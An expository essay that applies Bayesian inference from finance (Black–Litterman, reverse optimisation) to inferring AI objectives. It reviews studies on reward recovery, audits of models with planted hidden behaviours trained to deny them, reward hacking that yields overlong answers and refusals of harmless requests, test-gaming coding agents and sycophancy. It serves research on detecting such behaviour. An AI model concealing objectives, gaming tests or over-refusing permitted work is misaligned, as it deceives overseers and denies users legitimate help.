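The matrix τΣ describes uncertainty about returns on the assumption that the market portfolio is at least roughly optimal. Raising τ widens the prior but leaves its centre at Π. If a clerk has swapped the German and American weights, the prior for Germany is centred on 14.7% whatever the value of τ.

The formula also gives the same posterior standard deviation however far apart the prior and the view are. Suppose the investor's view of American shares is −10% instead of 5%, with the same uncertainty. The posterior mean is −1.2%, and its standard deviation is still 1.9 points. The two estimates are 17.6 points apart, almost five times the standard deviation we would expect for their difference. A sensible analyst would suspect that one of them is wrong, and would become less confident instead of settling on the midpoint.

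An analyst can assign some probability, say 10%, to the possibility that the holdings contain no information about returns. A small disagreement between the implied returns and a trusted view would barely change this probability, but a very large one would push it close to 100%. An observer of an AI system has even more need to allow for uninformative choices, because no market corrects the system's mistakes.

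### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

For an AI system, the objective implied by its behaviour takes the place of Π. Records of what its developers rewarded, the system's own statements and measurements of its internal activity can serve as views. Suppose the coding agent's objective is either to write working programs or to pass tests, and the observer initially gives each a probability of 50%. The table uses invented figures to show how four pieces of evidence, assumed to be independent, would change these probabilities.

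| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the agent wants working programs | Chance if it wants passing tests | Updated probability that it wants passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always repairs the program while the test file is locked | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Its training rewarded passing tests | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| It says it wants working programs | 99% | 90% | 73% |
| An internal measurement points to passing tests | 10% | 60% | 94% |

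Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds between two objectives by the ratio of its probability under one to its probability under the other. The agent's statement barely changes the odds, because an agent with either objective would probably make it. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the result, so an observer can start with the training records and then adjust the odds using the agent's behaviour.

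Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir described in 2007, applies this rule to every candidate reward function. The observer starts with a prior over rewards, uses a behavioural model to calculate how probable the observed actions are under each one, and multiplies that probability by the prior. The feasible reward set only separates rewards that fit from those that don't, while the posterior also reflects how well each one fits. But if two rewards always lead to the same behaviour, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. An observer can't tell the maximiser from the minimiser by collecting more logs, for instance, so one who thinks the minimiser unlikely has to build that into the prior.

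One way language models suit the method is that the observer knows the transition function exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action, so the next state is just the old text with the new token added. The observer loses this advantage when the model uses tools whose results the observer can't predict.

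Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian IRL to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They first trained models to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from what the models wrote. For each prompt, they paired a short continuation by the trained model, o⁺, with one by the original model, o⁻. They assumed that a text's reward is R(o) = θ′φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that summarises the text and θ is a list of unknown weights. Their prior for θ was a normal distribution centred on zero, and their behavioural model was

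P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)])).

This is the noisy agent's choice rule for two options, with α as one over the temperature.

They divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. To test the results, they trained the original model again, this time with the average reward from the posterior. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by wandering off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real classifier.

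Bou and colleagues also cite the narrowing of the posterior from round to round as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. This is weaker evidence than the retraining, because in their model every new comparison narrows the posterior, even if it contradicts the earlier ones. Similarly, the Black–Litterman posterior is equally narrow whether the view is 5% or −10%. The retraining shows that they recovered a usable version of a training signal they already knew, but it doesn't show what the trained model would pursue when its own objective differs from that signal.

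### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers need models whose hidden tendencies they already know to replace the invented figures in the coding agent's table with real ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a particular country. The researchers trained half of the models on documents that describe the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrate it, then trained all of them not to reveal it.

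The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
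| User sampling, many prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | The investigator supplies the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | Another auditing agent supplies conversations it has already held | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. Samuel Marks and co-authors had earlier used text completion and user sampling in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). All three techniques rely on the model's outputs, but they draw out text that it would not produce in ordinary conversation.

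Tools that look inside the model helped less. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%.

More evidence sometimes made the investigator worse. An investigator who weighs evidence correctly should do at least as well on average with an extra source as without it, apart from the time spent consulting it. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often neglected a tool, mistook noise for a signal, or failed to turn a useful clue into a hypothesis. A tool can also help with one behaviour and hurt with another. The Petri summaries raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that defer too readily to users, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for a behaviour involving animal welfare.

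These success rates aren't enough to fill in a table like the coding agent's. That calculation also needs the chance of a false alarm, which these results don't provide because all 56 models have a behaviour to find. Success also depends heavily on how a model acquired its behaviour. Text completion with many prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. Its advantage was modest on conversation-trained models and mostly vanished when they had the stronger training. An AI system that acquires an unwanted objective as a by-product of training will probably have read no document describing it, so the harder, conversation-trained cases are likely to be the better guide.

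### Evidence that shares its errors

He and Litterman assume that an investor's views are independent of the prior. Chen and colleagues give a version of the posterior that drops this assumption. With one asset, let s be the standard deviation of the prior, t that of the view, and c the correlation between their errors. The weight on the view is then

(s² − cst) / (s² + t² − 2cst).

When the prior and the view are equally uncertain, the view's weight is one half whatever the correlation, so the posterior mean for American shares is still 6.3%. But a correlation of 0.5 raises the posterior standard deviation from 1.9 percentage points to 2.3. The correlation matters more when the view is less reliable than the prior. If the view's standard deviation, t, is twice the prior's, s, and the correlation, c, is 0.5, the view should get no weight, whereas an investor who assumed independence would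 give it a weight of one fifth.

Different pieces of evidence about an AI system often share errors because they come from the same source. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure beliefs and goals separately, which neither reverse optimisation nor ordinary IRL does. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move around a small grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained classifiers called probes to read the model's position and other facts from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. They then applied IRL to 3,194 of the model's moves to infer how much it valued each state.

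They defined the belief–action gap as how much less value the model's move had than the best single move given its apparent beliefs. The average gap was 0.47 when they made the model choose immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. They concluded that some failures come from not acting on available information rather than from lacking it.

The two estimates are not independent, however. The inferred values depend on the same activations that the probes use to read the beliefs, so distorted activations can distort both. The values were also fitted to the same moves they were then used to evaluate, so a consistent mistake can look like a preference. The probes also became much less accurate after the model reasoned, identifying the right square 13% of the time instead of 35%. A vaguer belief makes the four possible moves look more alike, which can shrink the gap even if the model acts no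 more sensibly.

A broader measure, which compares each move with the best one for every position the model might be in, fell only from 0.68 to 0.58. On states the probes had not seen in training, it fell from 0.70 to 0.67. The inferred values predicted 45% of moves in new states, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions, so they are at best a rough description of the model's goals.

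Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the activations they read affect what the model does. Inserting reasoning from a different decision strongly changed the model's choice of move, but editing the activations directly had a limited effect. A probe can therefore find information in a model without finding what drives its behaviour, so an observer should not treat the probe's reading as a direct measurement of the objective.

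A system's statements can mislead for a different reason. Training can change them separately from its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and the models still flattered users or promoted themselves. A system's denials are least reliable when its objective gives it a reason to hide that objective, which is also when they matter most.

Training records avoid this problem because developers write them, but they overlap with behaviour in another way. If the coding agent's training rewarded passing tests, and the agent passes nearly every test in similar tasks, its behaviour mostly confirms that the training worked and adds little to what the record already implied about its objective.

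Ignoring such overlaps leads to overconfidence. Suppose the developers add a second probe to the evidence in the coding agent's table, and it also points to passing tests. If they treat it as independent, with the same error rates as the first, the probability that the agent wants passing tests rises from 94% to 99%. If both probes read the same feature of the same activations, the probability should stay at 94%. To find out which case is closer to the truth, the developers would have to test both probes on models with known objectives and check how often both are wrong on the same model.

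## Reverse optimisation tried on language models

In 1974, Sharpe proposed using investors' holdings to infer what they expect. Buchanan and Foster (2026) applied a similar inversion to twelve language models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They described two portfolios by expected return and volatility, asked a model to pick one, and inferred its risk aversion from many such choices.

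Black and Litterman fix the risk aversion and solve for expected returns, which are beliefs. Buchanan and Foster state the expected returns in the prompt and infer the model's risk aversion, which is part of its goal. Their answer is also much better determined than one from a single portfolio, because they can ask a model hundreds of questions to find two numbers.

### Reading a preference from one token

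The prompt labels the portfolios A and B and ends with the words "I choose Option", so the next token should be one of the labels. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It picks each token with probability proportional to exp(logit/τ), where τ is the temperature (here 1). The noisy agent follows the same rule, with rewards in place of logits. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its logits directly, so nobody has to estimate the probability of a rare choice from a log of choices.

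Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is equivalent to adding random noise from a particular distribution to each logit and picking the option with the highest total. Economists have used that model of choice since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s, but they have to estimate the utilities from people's choices. To read utilities from a language model's logits instead, Buchanan and Foster have to assume that an option's logit equals its utility, V, multiplied by a constant κ, plus a term that is the same for every option in the prompt. Their proof doesn't show that logits measure what a model values, because it works for any set of scores, including those of a randomly generated network.

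They use the quadratic utility

**V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),**

where μ is the expected return and σ the volatility, both in per cent. The expression in brackets is the average squared return, m. A positive β means the model dislikes risk, and a β of zero means it cares only about expected return. For small returns, β is roughly δ/200, so He and Litterman's δ of 2.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.0125.

The term shared by both options cancels when we subtract one logit from the other:

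u_A − u_B = κ(μ_A − μ_B) − κβ(m_A − m_B).

A regression of the logit gap on the two differences therefore gives two slopes, κ and −κβ. If an extra percentage point of return raises the gap by 0.3 and an extra unit of m lowers it by 0.0015, then κ is 0.3 and β is 0.0015/0.3, or 0.005. Misjudging the temperature would multiply both slopes by the same factor and leave β unchanged.

The researchers tested each of seven open-weight models on 680 pairs of portfolios, with returns from 2% to 18% and volatilities from 10% to 55%. In every pair, the portfolio with the higher return was also riskier. The makers of the other five models don't reveal enough of the logits, so the researchers asked those models about 400 pairs, 20 times in each order. They then used maximum likelihood to find the κ and β that make the observed answers most probable.

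Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in a list, so each pair of portfolios appeared in both orders. Suppose a model's logit gap in favour of option A is 1.5, and −0.5 after the portfolios swap labels. Half the difference, 1.0, is the preference for the portfolio first labelled A over the other. Half the sum, 0.5, is the preference for position A.

### Twelve risk-averse models

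All twelve models came out risk-averse. The table gives the estimates and the scores on three consistency tests, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Risk aversion (β) | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
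| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.003 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.003 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |

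The differences in β are large enough to matter to anyone who lets a model choose. If a portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 15%, an alternative with a volatility of 30% would need an expected return of about 10% for Qwen3 8B to accept it, and about 19% for Ministral 3 8B.

The standard errors are small, at most 0.0004 for the open-weight models, but they don't account for changes in the question's wording. Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings on those models. Gemma 4 barely changed, with a β between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both, so it was no longer unusually cautious. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0058 with one wording and to 0.0002, close to indifference to risk, with the other. The choice of wording can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. For some of these models, a margin of error that included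 the effect of wording would cover most of the β values in the table.

### Stable rankings, unstable strengths

Buchanan and Foster ran six tests of whether each model's choices fit a stable utility. Every model had a perfect score on two of them, monotonicity and continuity. Monotonicity means preferring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. In the continuity test, a portfolio gradually improves from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and the model's preference should switch to it along the way. Completeness, the probability that a model answers with one of the listed labels, was above 0.9 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.758. The models were also largely transitive, meaning that if they preferred A to B and B to C, they nearly always preferred A to C, although Claude Haiku 4.5 failed about one time in seven.

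The other two tests went badly. In the reflexivity test, both labels describe the same portfolio, so the model should be equally likely to pick either. A score of 0.836 corresponds to a split of 58% to 42%, and a score near zero means that the model almost always picks the same label. The test of irrelevant alternatives adds a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others, which should not change the odds between the original two. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to those odds changing by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2.

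Llama 3.1 8B does well here partly because its logits hardly respond to anything. An extra percentage point of return moves its logit gap by 0.04, compared with 1.5 for Gemma 4. The effect of the third portfolio is equivalent to a change in return of about 4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and under 2 for Gemma 4. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B is less stable than Gemma 4, even though it has the best score.

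Buchanan and Foster write that the preference for a position has no economic consequence because it shows only when the portfolios are identical. One of their checks contradicts this. They counted how often the open-weight models chose the same position when the portfolios were shown in both orders, which means the position decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that the estimated utility rated as equally good.

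These failures make an inferred objective less reliable for measuring how strongly a model prefers an option than for ranking options. If a model chooses A over B by 4 to 1, the inversion for noisy agents makes A worth 1.4α more than B, where α is the temperature. If adding a useless third option raises the odds to 60 to 1, the same formula gives 4.1α, and the data don't show which figure is right. A ranks above B in both cases. But if the third option had shifted the odds towards B by the same factor, the model would have preferred B. Rankings are therefore reliable only for options that are far apart in value.

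Averaging over both orders keeps a constant preference for position A from affecting β. However, β then describes the model's average behaviour across two prompts, while a user who asks for advice gets an answer to only one of them. The size of the position effect also varies from pair to pair. For Qwen3 8B, the effect favoured A on the 680 pairs chosen for the main estimate and B on randomly drawn pairs. The model's β was 0.0031 in both cases, which suggests that the averaging works.

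### Checking against a known answer

Nobody knows the true risk aversion of an ordinary language model, so Buchanan and Foster trained two models towards values they chose. For each pair of portfolios in a training set, they computed the logit gap that the quadratic utility implies for a chosen β. They then adjusted Llama 3.1 8B to bring its logit gaps closer to those targets. They also penalised it for favouring an option because of its position or reacting to a useless third option.

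One model had a target β of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and the other had a target of 0.0045. On pairs outside the training set, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their reported standard errors, the targets are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. The differences are still small in practice, at 13% and 1% of the target.

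The experiment confirms that the estimator works when a model's logits follow the assumed quadratic formula. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary models' logits follow that formula, because the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same quantity that the estimator measures, in the same question format. The formula accounts for over 99% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' logit gaps. For the ordinary open-weight models, it accounts for 89% to 98% on the specially chosen pairs and only 48% to 71% on randomly drawn ones.

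The result also doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model would be cautious in other tasks, such as writing a page of financial advice. A harder check would be to make a model cautious in some other way, perhaps by training it on essays in favour of safe investments, and then see whether its one-token choices reflect the change.

Buchanan and Foster had earlier fine-tuned a pair of models with a simpler method. These models scored only 0.59 and 0.36 on the consistency test for irrelevant alternatives, but their estimated β values were still 0.0045 and 0.0001, as intended. A model can therefore fail that test badly even when its risk aversion can be inferred accurately from its choices between two options.

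### From one token to many

Limiting the answer to one token avoids the ambiguity of potential shaping, which affects longer text. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that in models trained to imitate example texts, the log-probability of each token equals a reward plus the change in a potential. A high logit may then mean only that a token is a good way to begin a sentence. If the answer stops after one token, nothing comes next to be valued. (A model that learned from longer answers may still score a label partly by the explanation it would normally go on to write.)

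A drawback of this design is that all twelve models, including the 2024 model GPT-4o, answered without reasoning first, and few people would let a model manage money that way. Buchanan and Foster say they measure the default preference a model brings "before it reasons". As a check, they asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing.

| Model | β, immediate answer | β, after reasoning | Advantage of position A, immediate answer | Advantage of position A, after reasoning |
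|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.30 | −1.14 |

Reasoning made two of the models much less cautious and the other two somewhat more so. It also strengthened the position effect, measured here in logits, in every model. Only part of that increase comes from the logits responding more strongly to everything. For Llama 3.1 8B, listing an investment as option A had the same effect as raising its return by about 4.5 percentage points before reasoning and about 14 after it. A one-token estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the same model will choose after a paragraph of reasoning. We should expect it to be a worse guide to an agent that researches investments for hours and trades several times, although this experiment did not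 include sequences of decisions.

It is also unclear whose risk aversion the experiment measures. A language model has no portfolio, so it may pick the safer option because it predicts that a sensible investor would, or that the user would want it to. Stating the returns in the prompt fixes the model's beliefs about the portfolios but not its beliefs about the user. If the choice depends on what the model believes the user prefers, β partly reflects that belief.

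### Consistency across budgets

Many experiments that give models different roles to play use budget choices, which researchers can check with GARP, a test of whether any stable objective could explain a set of purchases. The best-known early result comes from *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong, 2023). Andrews recounts that GPT-3.5 divided budgets in problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others, and that its average cost efficiency index was above 0.997 out of 1 in all four, higher than that of human subjects.

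Those problems had only two goods and fairly few budgets. With two goods, any inconsistency shows up between some pair of choices, so the test can't detect the longer cycles that are possible with three or more goods. Andrews suggests richer tests, since language models will answer as many questions as researchers want to ask.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) varied the procedure instead. Four models each made 25 choices in a row, dividing 100 points between two accounts. In the risk version, chance decided which account paid out. In the social version, one account belonged to somebody else. The researchers ran each version 100 times with each model.

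| Model | Average index, risk | Average index, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Humans, range of earlier studies | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

The two smaller models were less consistent when all 25 problems were in one prompt, and also when they chose from a list of possible answers instead of naming any number. Neither change affected the consistency of the two larger models. But in a second set of experiments, with games about sharing, bargaining, cooperation and risk, the list of answers significantly changed the choices of all four models in about half the games. A model can therefore pass GARP in two formats and reveal different preferences in each.

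Roles had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues told the models to act as people of various ages, sexes, ethnic groups and occupations. None of these roles significantly changed the index, but roles did change the preferences in the games. Because the models behaved consistently within a role but differently between roles, an inferred objective belongs to the model in a particular role. For this reason, Andrews advises keeping the role fixed within each test. To learn what an AI system will do in deployment, an observer would have to test it in the role that its deployment instructions create.

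According to Andrews, a 2025 study by Wen contradicted Wang and colleagues, finding that roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Tak and co-authors (2026) tested the axioms of expected utility, a stricter standard for choices under risk, and found widespread violations, though models that reasoned for longer complied much better. Reasoning may therefore make a model's choices more consistent, but Buchanan and Foster's check suggests that its answer may still depend on the order of the options.

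Wang and colleagues' models could see their previous choices, which may also have inflated the index, because a model could stay consistent by repeating whatever rule it had used at the start. Buchanan and Foster asked every question in a separate session, which better tests whether a model already has a preference when the session starts.

### Recovering a reward from text

In a choice between two portfolios, only two attributes matter, and the researchers know both. The relevant attributes of ordinary text aren't known in advance, so an observer has to learn what the reward depends on as well as how much each attribute counts. Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt to do this for language models. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the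 reward. They then tried to recover that reward by training another network to score the trained model's text higher than the original model's.

The best recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 80% accuracy for the smaller model and 78% for the larger, but their correlation with the true reward was low and unstable. This is possible because a reward can put most texts in the correct group without giving each one the right score. Accuracy also varied widely between runs with the same settings, from below 30% to above 80% for the smaller model. On an evenly split set of texts, 30% is worse than guessing, so some runs must have learned something close to the opposite of the true reward. Nobody could have identified the good runs without the true reward to compare them against.

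Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. In the smaller model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 3.5%, slightly below the 4.1% reached with the true reward. In the larger model, it rose from 23.7% to 24.7%. Training on the true reward had lowered it only to 23.5%, so the larger model's behaviour had hardly changed and contained little evidence of what its trainers had rewarded.

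Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, got much better results with a more careful version of the same comparison. Their method, IR³, assumes that training makes a response more likely in proportion to exp(R/α), starting from the original model's probabilities. Taking logarithms gives

R = α log(π_trained/π_original) + constant,

which is the closed-form inversion for noisy agents with the original model as the baseline. Nobody can list every possible response to a prompt, so the method estimates the ratio indirectly. A network sees one response from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to pick out the trained model's response. The score that does this best is the reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

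The researchers knew the true rewards because they had trained copies of Llama 2 7B on five existing reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two gave the same ranking for 84% to 88% of response pairs. The assumption about behaviour was also close to correct by design, since it describes the optimum of the standard training method they used. An observer of an unfamiliar system would have less reason to trust that assumption.

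Beigi and colleagues then used several methods to reproduce the trained model from the original. GPT-4 compared each copy's answers with the trained model's, so a win rate of 50% means it rated them equally good.

| How the copy was trained | Average true reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitating the trained model's text | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Maximising the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
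| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Maximising the true reward (the trained model itself) | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The best copy came from direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the trained model's responses over the original's without producing a separate reward. Somebody who only wants to reproduce the behaviour therefore doesn't need IR³. Researchers recover an explicit reward so that they can examine it and predict what would happen if it changed.

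Beigi and colleagues did both to find reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well without being what the developers wanted. They split the recovered reward into many small components and looked for those that were unusually high on known examples of hacking. In models that had learned to write overlong answers, 22 components stood out, corresponding to habits such as restating points and adding needless caveats. When the researchers tested the components by scoring new responses, a hacked response scored higher than a clean one about 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hacking.

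They then retrained the models with a penalty on those components. In models that had become too cautious, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23% to 8%, while refusals of harmful ones stayed at about 90%. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed part of the inferred objective and the behaviour changed as expected.

The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the hacking in question, so it can't be relied on to find a kind that nobody has thought of. It also recovers only what training changed. If the original model already flattered users and the trained one flatters them just as much, the ratio is unaffected and the method assigns flattery no reward. Even a perfect result would describe the training signal, which may differ from the objective the model acquired.

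### Weighing honesty against kindness

IR³ learns a reward with almost no assumptions about what it contains. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a short list of goals borrowed from psychology. In its main task, someone who has baked a cake asks what the speaker thinks of it. The model is told the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses among eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

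The psychological model assumes that speakers weigh three goals: helping the listener learn the truth, making the listener feel good, and coming across as a certain kind of person. A number φ describes that kind of person, from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. The speaker chooses among the remarks by the usual noisy rule. The researchers use the remarks a language model picks to infer φ, the weights on the three goals, and how consistently it pursues them.

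They also asked each language model separately which words fit which opinions. This matters because a model that calls a two-star cake "good" may be giving weight to the baker's feelings, or it may treat "good" as an accurate description of two stars. This is like asking investors for their own covariance matrix instead of assuming they use the correct one.

The researchers had no true weights to compare with their estimates, so they relied on weaker checks. On held-out choices, the estimated weights gave an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for random weights. The estimates therefore help to predict behaviour, but random weights are a weak baseline. The researchers also told the models which goal to pursue. Instructions to be informative raised both φ and the weight on the truth, and instructions to make the listener feel good lowered both. These changes were larger than those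 seen in people given similar instructions. Without any such instruction, letting the models reason briefly raised φ by 0.23, which means their choices gave more weight to seeming informative.

One result shows that accurate predictions can leave the objective in doubt. When the instruction was to make the listener feel good, the inferred weight on that goal was low and the weight on appearances was high. Murthy and colleagues see this as a sign of sycophancy, in which a language model puts more weight on seeming kind than on being kind. But a flattering remark serves both purposes, so the eight remarks may not be enough to tell them apart. Murthy and colleagues also warn that a model with this many parts can be hard to fit reliably. Having the speaker leave an anonymous note might help, because a speaker who only wanted to seem kind would then have less reason to praise a bad cake.
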